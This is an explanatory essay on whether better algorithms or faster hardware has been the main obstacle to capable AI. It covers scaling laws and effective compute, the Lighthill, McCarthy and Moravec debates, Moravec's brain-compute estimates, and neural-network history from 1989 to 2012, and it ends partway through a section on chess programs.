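# Algorithms or Hardware: Which Is the Main Obstacle to Capable AI?

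## What the question means and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence improves when people write better software and when they run it on faster or cheaper computers. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about which of the two the field lacks. Some think nobody yet knows the methods that would make a machine broadly capable, and that a faster computer only runs an inadequate method faster. Others think that good enough methods have often existed, but that computers were too slow and expensive for researchers to try them properly and see their worth.

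The disagreement over algorithms and hardware usually starts when a method works on a small problem. Suppose a program plans a robot's errands by trying every possible sequence of actions and keeping the best one. With ten actions to choose from and plans five steps long, it has 100,000 sequences to examine, and it does well. One observer concludes that the method is sound and needs a bigger machine. Another thinks it worked only because the problem was small, since every further step multiplies the work by ten and a computer a million times faster would manage eleven steps instead of five. In this case, the second observer is right. For most methods, and especially for programs that learn from examples, nobody can calculate in advance how much a faster computer would help, so both observers can cite the same result as evidence for their view.

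### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about algorithms and hardware are often answering different questions. One historical question is whether the ideas of a given date would have sufficed if hardware had been unlimited. Taken literally, the answer is always yes, because one could search through possible designs until one of them worked. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore limits the amount of computing ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude, a factor of ten). It asks what people could have built by the end of 2020, with the ideas they had, if every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. A large project that actually used about 10^23 arithmetic operations would have had about 10^35.

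The bound matters because one project in the post, a simulation of evolution run until something intelligent appears, would exceed it. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that this would take about 10^41 operations, a million times the budget, so the designers would still have to contribute some ingenuity. The post's author gives a 90 percent chance that the extra computing would have led to AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. That figure is a judgement about imagined projects, and readers with other intuitions can reasonably put it much lower. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of projects that could help forecast AI, proposes more modest versions of the test: giving modern hardware to someone who uses only the neural-network methods of the 1970s or 1980s, and having a modern researcher solve a 1980s problem on a 1980s machine.

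A funder with a fixed budget needs to know whether the next million dollars would buy more progress as computer time or as salaries. AI Impacts suggests measuring this by running the same program on somewhat better hardware, and successive programs on the same hardware. Such measurements become less reliable as the differences in hardware or software grow, because software generally has to be designed for the hardware it runs on. The answer also depends on how far computing and research labour can substitute for each other. Many tasks can be done with either crude software on a large machine or refined software on a small one, but this substitution may have a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which adding research labour to a fixed stock of computing pushes output towards a ceiling.

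People may also be unable to find good ideas without large machines. If so, "algorithms or hardware" is a poor way to put the choice, since better hardware would be one of the causes of better algorithms. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes two ways this could happen. Researchers may have plenty of decent ideas that they cannot explore on the computers they own. Or they may already know a better algorithm, but it has so much overhead that it is only worth using on a larger machine.

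Worse, researchers may try an idea, see it fail and drop it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that suits them badly can be judged a failure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that training on human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Researchers could think of the idea while working with small models, but they needed a large one to learn whether it worked.

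The same person can give opposite answers to these questions. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec blamed weak computers for the field's disappointing results. His adviser John McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the day might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power, but that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase.

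### Compute, loss and scaling laws

The units used to compare the two inputs come from machine learning. A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the task is to predict the next token.

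Compute is an amount of calculation. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for training is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a network with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second or, in the older literature, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A machine that performs 10^15 floating-point operations a second for one day delivers roughly 10^20 FLOP. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations from the time, power and equipment needed to perform them, and two laboratories can pay very different prices for the same number of FLOP.

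Researchers usually measure the result of training by the loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of one in two, the loss on that token is one bit; at one in eight, it is three bits. Researchers average this loss over text that the model did not see in training, and a lower average is better. Even a perfect model would have an average loss above zero because, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains, text is itself somewhat unpredictable.

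A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources spent. In its simplest form, with *C* for compute, it reads:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A model's loss equals a floor, $L_{\infty}$, plus a constant *A* times compute to the power $-\alpha$. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the floor the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss, because only the second shrinks as compute grows. A larger $\alpha$ makes it shrink faster. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which makes adding hardware a very expensive way to improve.

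The formula describes well-run training. The same compute can produce different losses, depending on whether people train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot, and on how well they choose the hyperparameters (settings the model does not learn, such as how much each training step adjusts it). *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) therefore keeps only the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits the curve to those points. The formula is also an empirical summary of the range that experiments have covered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between regimes.

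The formula also shows why a small success can be hard to interpret. Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the unpredictability of the data, but only on the assumption that an infinitely large network of the kind they used could match the data exactly. A method without this capacity would level off at a higher loss. In an invented example, one method has a loss of 1 + 3*C*^−0.1 and another has a loss of 2.5 + 1.5*C*^−0.2, where *C* is compute measured in multiples of one small test run. On the test run, both have a loss of 4 and are improving at the same rate. At ten times the compute, their losses are 3.38 and 3.45, a gap that a careless experimenter could miss. At a million times the compute, the first method's loss has fallen to 1.75, while the second's is near 2.6 and will never fall below 2.5. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore look at the same small result and each be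 right about a different method.

### Putting methods and machines on one scale

Better methods also lower the loss, and researchers usually express the improvement as compute saved. A new method's compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "compute-equivalent gain" and describes it as a common measure for otherwise dissimilar improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses *C* and the new one does as well with *C*/*f*, the gain at that point is *f*.

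Under the scaling law, the conversion can turn small improvements into large multipliers. Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by 5 percent at every level of compute, and $\alpha$ is again 0.05. To get the same reduction from hardware alone, the old method would need (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8, times the compute. A technique that "nearly tripled efficiency" therefore did not make the model three times as good. If the new method changes the exponent and not just the constant, the gain varies with the compute at which it is measured and is called scale-dependent. If the old method levels off above the target loss, it could not reach the target on any machine, so the gain has no finite value.

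Effective compute combines the two inputs by multiplying the compute used by the compute-efficiency gain over a fixed reference method. Suppose a laboratory once trained a model with 10^21 FLOP. It now has a method that needs a quarter of the compute for the same result, and it runs that method on ten times the compute, 10^22 FLOP. The old method would have needed 4 × 10^22 FLOP to do as well, so effective compute has risen fortyfold. Because the factors multiply, people use logarithms to divide the credit between them. Here the tenfold increase in hardware accounts for about 62 percent of the growth and the fourfold improvement in method for about 38 percent. The same accounting works for rates. If methods improve so that a fixed result takes half as much compute each year, then, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts it, effective compute doubles every twelve months, even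 with no increase in hardware.

The 62 and 38 percent are useful figures, but they describe only what went into the final run. The laboratory may have found its better method only by trying hundreds of variants on the larger machine. If so, part of the credit for the method belongs to the hardware, and the logarithmic calculation doesn't account for that.

The measured gain can also change with the choice of performance measure and reference method. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is relative to a particular measure of performance, such as loss on a test set, and is harder to measure than training compute. Algorithmic progress normally means that better methods lower the compute needed for a given result, but many estimates also count the effect of better training data, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

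Distillation, the practice of training a small model on the output of a larger one, makes the small model look very efficient because the usual count of training compute omits what went into the larger model. Epoch AI notes that copying from an existing model does not give access to higher capabilities than the field already had.

### Why the obstacle varies with date and budget

The main obstacle to capable AI depends on the date, the budget and the target level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a single developer whose budget buys operations at current hardware prices and who uses current methods to turn those operations into performance. Cheaper hardware or better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and raise the level that a given budget can reach, which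 it calls the performance effect.

Suppose that some capability takes 10^24 FLOP with current methods. A university group that can afford 10^22 has a hundredth of the compute it needs, though it may understand the method perfectly well. Cheaper chips would help it, and so would a hundredfold efficiency gain that someone else discovers and publishes. A company that can afford 10^25 reached that capability some time ago. If no method it knows can reach its next target with any amount of compute, it needs a new idea. If a known method would reach the target with more compute, the company is short of compute like the university, but at a larger scale.

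The answer also depends on the date, for the same reason. When the known methods gain little from extra computing power, cheap computing goes to waste and the main obstacle is a lack of ideas. A method that keeps improving with more compute can quickly make hardware the main obstacle, because machines that seemed more than large enough a year earlier are now too small.

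## The dispute of the 1970s: Moravec, McCarthy and Lighthill

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities, was receiving more and more grant applications for artificial intelligence. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), which the council published in 1973. He found respectable work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but he thought a general-purpose problem-solving program was as remote as ever.

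### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill argued that one general cause of the disappointment was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows much faster.

How much faster depends on the problem. Suppose a program has 100 facts and must find the three that together solve a puzzle. It has 161,700 groups of three to check. With 1,000 facts it has about 166 million, so ten times the knowledge takes about a thousand times the work. A computer a thousand times faster could do that work in about the same time. But if the solution may need any number of facts, the number of possible groups doubles with each fact added. A computer that can check a million groups in the time available can then handle about 20 facts, and one a thousand times faster can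 handle only about 30.

Lighthill thought that AI's general methods faced the second kind of growth. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to prove mathematical theorems by programming general procedures taken from logic. He wrote that these attempts had failed because of the explosion, which was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He made the same complaint about speech recognition, where programs that learned from successive speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

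The most impressive small success of the time was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it but did not accept it as evidence for a general method. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to block any extension to a much wider subject. This was a forecast, based on the general behaviour of combinations rather than on timings of the program in larger worlds. He also acknowledged that weak computers were one reason researchers kept to table-top worlds.

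He thought the programs that did work succeeded because people had put a great deal of knowledge about the subject into them. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for judging positions, and less to the computer's speed and reliability.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field Lighthill was judging, answered this argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" was their usual word for a device that reduces it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

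A small search tree shows what such a device is worth. Suppose a game program considers 36 moves at every turn and looks four moves ahead. It has 36^4, or about 1.7 million, lines of play to examine. If a rule discards all but the six most promising moves each time, the same machine can look eight moves ahead, because 6^8 is the same number. In general, a program that can examine *N* lines of play, with *b* options at each move, reaches a depth of

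$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

Without the rule, the program would need a machine 1.7 million times faster to look eight moves ahead. The rule also makes later hardware more useful, because a further millionfold increase in speed adds nearly eight moves to the search with six options but fewer than four to the search with 36. Both searches still grow exponentially, and the rule only helps if it seldom discards the best move. McCarthy reported that this was where chess programs usually failed, as they lost more often because they had not examined a line of play than because they had misjudged the position at the end of one.

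McCarthy thought AI's central difficulty was representing knowledge of the world in a program. He thought master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily put general patterns of position into their programs. He also criticised his colleagues for what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. Without that analysis, nobody can tell whether a small success will extend to a larger problem. Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed about whether AI had a future as a general science, but neither thought hardware was its main obstacle.

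### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec thought hardware was the main obstacle. He was working at Stanford on a vehicle that would steer by television camera, and it needed far more computing power than his laboratory's machine had. His essay of May 1976 began with animals. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates. He described a filmed octopus that tried many times to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, and finally gripped the bowl and pulled out the cork. Birds do some difficult kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if evolution had arrived at intelligence by several routes, it might be easier to construct than people assumed.

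The routes were not wholly separate, since by Moravec's own account molluscs and vertebrates both descend from an animal that already had a simple net of nerve cells. The evidence supports the view that intelligence does not depend on one lucky arrangement of the brain, but it is less relevant to whether programmers in 1976 knew a workable one.

He next compared AI to aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early builders lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Once they had flown some poor aeroplanes, they could improve the aerodynamics by experience. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. He blamed this partly on snobbery, because influential people in the field wanted it to resemble theoretical physics.

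Moravec's analogy depends on his claim that researchers already knew "brute force" solutions to most AI problems, meaning methods that would work given enough calculation. He thought they were looking for methods that needed less computation, without evidence that any existed. A faster machine would let them run the competing brute-force methods and see which was best. Lighthill's argument, if correct, breaks the analogy for many of these methods, because enough extra power will lift a badly shaped aircraft but does little for a search in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

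Moravec's main example was vision, where the work grows much more gently. He compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, in these steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points, or pixels.
2. A thin layer of nerve cells performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so he allowed a thousand operations per picture.
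3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.
4. On a PDP-10, a carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds.
5. The human visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times faster.

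Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s. This figure assumed programs written in machine language. Interpreted Lisp, which many AI researchers preferred because it made programs easier to write, would have required 10 to 100 times as many computers.

He made a second estimate for the whole nervous system. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off once a millisecond, they can produce 40 × 10^12 bits of change a second. By a similar count, the PDP-10 could produce at most about 10^7. He summarised the difference as a factor of about a million. This method measures how many different states a system can pass through rather than how many useful calculations it performs, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

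The vision estimate does explain how Moravec and Lighthill could see different obstacles in the same field. An image with sixteen times as many pixels takes sixteen times as long to filter, so a machine sixteen times faster can filter it in the original time. In theorem proving, faster hardware doesn't make up for larger problems so simply. Moravec later made a similar distinction in *The Universal Robot* (1991), where he judged that ordinary computers were about equal to people in narrow reasoning tasks such as chess and proving theorems, but a million times less capable in perception and movement. He also used Lighthill's phrase when he warned that everyday knowledge would overwhelm existing reasoning programs because each new fact could interact with all the others.

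### McCarthy's test

McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he doubted that the ideas of the day would suffice even on far faster machines. He also wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. These opinions are consistent, because both imply that the main shortage was of ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy did concede that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase, but this concerned how soon people would find the ideas and did not contradict his other opinions.

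McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions were known "simply false", and proposed a way to check it. A slow computer gives the same answers as a fast one, only later. By Moravec's figures, a complete analysis of one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, on a machine Moravec had already used for several times as long. On the KL-10, a newer model, McCarthy estimated 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If researchers knew how to solve vision by brute force, they could start the program in the evening and show the result the next morning.

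The test favored Moravec because McCarthy's figure of 160,000 seconds left out the saving from skipping unnecessary operations, which McCarthy thought should be larger than Moravec allowed. With Moravec's own reduction from 1.6 million to 100,000, the older machine would have needed less than three hours.

A successful run would have been strong evidence for Moravec, because it would have shown that a method for analysing that picture existed and needed only more speed to be practical. Success on one picture could still be luck, or the program might have been fitted to it, so the experimenter would need a varied set of pictures chosen in advance. But if nobody could write down the thousand operations to run, the field in 1976 lacked a method, and a faster machine would not have immediately supplied one. McCarthy had the better argument on the narrow claim about *known* solutions, because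 a programmer cannot work out which operations to perform from an estimate of how many the brain performs.

### Why one slow run is not enough

Researchers still have to find the method, which takes many runs. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave the example of his vehicle, whose program tracked objects from one picture to the next and judged their distance from how they shifted as the vehicle moved. He had written the program to compute as little as possible, but it still needed several minutes for each frame. He often had to wait hours, while it processed tens of frames, to learn whether a change had improved it.

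Many of Moravec's ideas for improving the program would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower, so that each test took days or weeks. One idea was to take pictures more often than every two feet. This needed very little new programming, and he was almost certain it would help, but he could not reasonably try it.

The same arithmetic applies to McCarthy's test. Suppose a researcher needs 30 pictures to judge each version of a program, at 160,000 seconds a picture. One version takes 56 days of continuous computing, so the researcher can test six or seven versions a year. The KL-10 raises this to about 33. On a machine that needs one second per picture, the same test takes half a minute. All three machines are fast enough to demonstrate a finished program, but a researcher who had to test a thousand versions to find that program would need about 150 years on the slowest machine.

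McCarthy's test therefore separates two claims that Moravec had treated as one. Even if Moravec was wrong that the solutions were already known, he could be right that slow computers were keeping people from discovering them. His account of the vehicle is good evidence for the second claim, though it comes from one researcher whose task needed unusually heavy computing. A theorist working on how to represent knowledge might have gained much less from a faster machine.

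Memory is a further difficulty, because more time can make up for low speed but not for a lack of storage. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-pixel picture at eight bits a pixel would have filled 85 percent of it. Disks could have helped with a simple sequence of filters. Moravec gave the rate of a disk channel as 6.4 million bits a second, so moving such a picture would take little more than a second, compared with 160 seconds to process it. Disks would help much less with a program that constantly jumps between many stored items. Moravec expected this problem if anyone simulated his proposed network of many processors on an ordinary computer. He thought the constant disk traffic would allow only trivial tests, which would be unrepresentative.

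Researchers did later demonstrate narrower tasks slowly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, mentioned programs that took about an hour to find three-dimensional objects in clutter on a 10-MIPS computer, and would take a few seconds on a 10,000-MIPS machine. In these cases the method existed before affordable hardware could make it useful, as Moravec had supposed. But finding parts in a bin is a much narrower task than human vision, and he added that careers were too short and computer memories too small for much more elaborate experiments.

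### What an estimate based on the brain assumes

Moravec's later estimates started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot programs performed similar operations. In the 1998 version, the retina detects edges or motion at a million places, ten times a second. A robot program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

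In the last step he scaled by volume, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. By the same paper's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, 100 billion against 100 million. Scaling by neurons would give 10^12, a hundredth of the estimate he got from volume.

Moravec made a larger assumption about the software: that very efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 10^14 instructions a second leaves 1,000 a second for each neuron. He acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can emit 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. To write the more efficient programs, people would have to know what each group computes. The estimate is therefore roughly the speed a computer needs if somebody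 has already solved much of the algorithmic problem. Without that knowledge, a builder might have to simulate the neurons in more detail and would need a faster machine.

Finding or training a program may take more computing than running it, as the vehicle experiments had shown on a small scale. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot programs on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a machine that fits in a robot, and then copy the results. A laboratory whose hardware only matched the computing power of a brain might therefore be able to run a finished mind but not develop one.

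Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess, a task it had not evolved for, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If his estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate.

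### How the estimate and the forecasts changed

In his 2004 account, Moravec traces the revisions to the early 1970s, when he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. The table combines that account with the forecasts in his essays from that time.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Forecast for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | About ten years, through a project on the scale of the Apollo programme costing a few billion dollars |
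| 1976–78 | Vision and neurons compared with a PDP-10 | About a million PDP-10s, or roughly 10^12 | Ten years, for a million dollars |
| End of the 1970s | As before | 10^12 | About 20 years, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |

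In 1976 Moravec based his forecast on the price of transistors, which had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall over the next five years, followed by a tenfold fall over the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so by 1986, after a thousandfold fall in price, the same sum would buy the million machines he needed.

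The hundredfold rise in the estimate explains only part of the later delay. If prices fall tenfold every five years, it adds ten years. Moravec also stopped expecting anyone to spend a million dollars on one artificial mind, and cutting the budget to $1,000 adds another 15 years, which brings the date to about 2011. Most of the remaining delay, a decade or more, arose because he had expected prices to fall faster than they did. According to his 2004 account, the computers that AI researchers used stayed near 1 MIPS until about 1990, although that speed became much cheaper. He wrote that robots began to do things that had once seemed impossible only as their computers grew faster over the following decade.

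All these dates are for hardware. In 1978 Moravec expected software to keep pace, because large computers are a great help to programmers, so he predicted that machines that think as well as people were ten years away, as were the computers to run them. He later gave the two separate dates. In 1998 he expected sufficiently powerful hardware to be cheap in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with that much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

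## What happened to old methods when machines grew

By 1998, Moravec had two decades of results to compare with his 1976 argument. His paper comparing computers with the brain also listed what AI programs had achieved on machines of different speeds. He concluded that the programs' performance tended to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers.

| Speed | Vision and driving | Reading and speech |
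|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or spot on a mottled background | |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans | Reading most printed and typewritten text |
| 100 MIPS | Following moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Learning unusual typefaces from examples; transcribing any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words |
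| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings | |

The programs on the faster machines in this table also used different methods, as Moravec himself pointed out, so the table doesn't show the effect of speed alone. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted to extract information with as little computation as possible. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses, using so many parameters that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could. The character-recognition programs of the late 1980s had hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while the best ones of 1998 learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, the speech program in the table, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

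The 10-MIPS and 100-MIPS readers therefore differ not only in hardware but also in method, amount of data and how much experience the field had when they were built. To isolate the effect of hardware, researchers would have to run the old reader on the new machine, or the new reader slowly on the old one. Moravec reported neither experiment. He did offer a plausible reason for the timing of the change in method, which is that learning takes a great deal of calculation. If so, faster machines were partly responsible for the new method too.

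Moravec's better evidence is the three decades to 1990, when AI researchers' machines stayed near 1 MIPS while general computing power, by his account, grew a hundred-thousandfold. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to shrinking budgets. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines by the 1970s, $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The price of computing fell at about the same rate as the budget for each machine, so the speed stayed the same. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

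After 1990 the computing power available to a single program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

Computer chess offers a rough comparison with the rest of AI. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess ratings rose steadily from 1956 to 1997, while other branches of AI had slow machines and modest results. But chess also had fixed rules, an exact measure of success and a search procedure that could use any amount of speed. While machines elsewhere were still slow, researchers also developed statistical models of speech and better ways of training neural networks,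 and the programs of the 1990s relied on them.

### Neural networks from 1989 to 2012

The history of neural networks best supports the view that a lack of adequate hardware can hold back a good method for decades. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* notes that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of these networks, complained that computers lacked the power to run large ones. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which traces a network's error back through its layers to find how each parameter should change.

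Three years later Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The network had 9,760 parameters. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels each. The network then misread about 5 percent of 2,007 new digits. This was a useful result, but on a small problem, and for the next twenty years many computer vision researchers preferred other methods.

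In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland came close to running the old method on a new machine. They used plain networks and ordinary backpropagation to read digits from MNIST, a larger standard collection. Their best network had about 12 million parameters, and they trained it on a continual supply of slightly distorted copies of the images. A graphics card, designed to draw video games, trained it about 40 times faster than their ordinary processor. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. Most of what they had added to the old method was a larger network, the distorted copies and hardware fast enough to train on them.

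AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is more famous but harder to interpret. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards and used roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, several million times as many as LeCun's. But the designers had also adopted newer techniques, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't simply memorise the examples. They also had a vast set of hand-labelled photographs.

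Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried to separate these influences in 2022 by rebuilding the 1989 network. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and used the same number of them. Training had taken three days in 1989 but took about 90 seconds on his laptop. He then added modern techniques one at a time, without enlarging the network. *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a teaching exercise from Chameleon, a computing facility for researchers, now takes students through the same steps.

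| Techniques, each added to those above it | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| Modern procedure for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler formula for each artificial neuron | 32 |

The newer ideas removed about 60 percent of the errors, so researchers in 1989 were short of ideas as well as hardware. More data helped too. With 50,000 images, the old techniques made 54 errors and the new ones made 24. But the new techniques needed almost four times as much training, so a run would have taken nearly twelve days in 1989. Karpathy then ran out of improvements. Many later inventions help only much larger networks, and he concluded that someone who traveled back to 1989 would soon need a bigger computer.

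The individual steps in the table are less reliable than the overall fall in errors. With about 80 errors, a difference of five could easily be chance. Karpathy also checked each change against the same test digits, which probably makes the final result look slightly better than it is.

A larger difficulty is that he already knew which ideas to try. Other researchers had found them over three decades, often on much faster machines, and he could test each one in minutes. Someone in 1989 would have waited days for each result and would have had to try the bad ideas too. The rerun measures how much the ideas helped a small network, but leaves out the work of finding them.

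### Why blocks-world programs did not grow

SHRDLU, Winograd's program that conversed about blocks on a table, was at least as impressive for its time as LeCun's digit reader. It did not grow into a general system, although computers became millions of times faster. A faster machine would only have given the same replies sooner, because Winograd had written the grammar, the word meanings and the procedures for moving blocks himself. To extend the program to kitchens or hospitals, someone would have had to write more rules and make them work with the existing ones.

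The small success was also narrower than it looked. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the program's famous conversation line by line. The program could probably handle questions close to the ones in that conversation, but nobody had tried to make it reliable enough for other people to use.

In LeCun's case, the computer could do most of the extra work of moving from digits to photographs. People supplied different examples and a larger network, and the computer set the new parameters through training. People still had to label the photographs, but a worker can label one in seconds without knowing anything about the program. By contrast, adding a rule to SHRDLU required a skilled programmer who understood the existing rules.

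An observer in the 1970s or 1980s could therefore have usefully asked, of any small success, what the program would do with a computer a thousand times faster. A neural network could be larger or train for longer, and a chess program could look further ahead. SHRDLU would have had almost no use for the extra speed. The observer would also have needed to measure how much the program improved with each increase in speed, because a search through every possible sequence of actions can use any amount of speed and look only a few steps further ahead.

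### Old and new programs in chess

Chess allows this measurement, because old programs still run and ratings give a common scale. If one player is rated *D* points above another on the Elo scale, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of about 76 percent.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 looks like a clear win for hardware. The machine examined 200 million positions a second. Its 1985 ancestor examined 50,000, according to a timeline in Coding Horror's *Chess*. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the designers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points. By that rule, the 4,000-fold increase was worth about 720 points.

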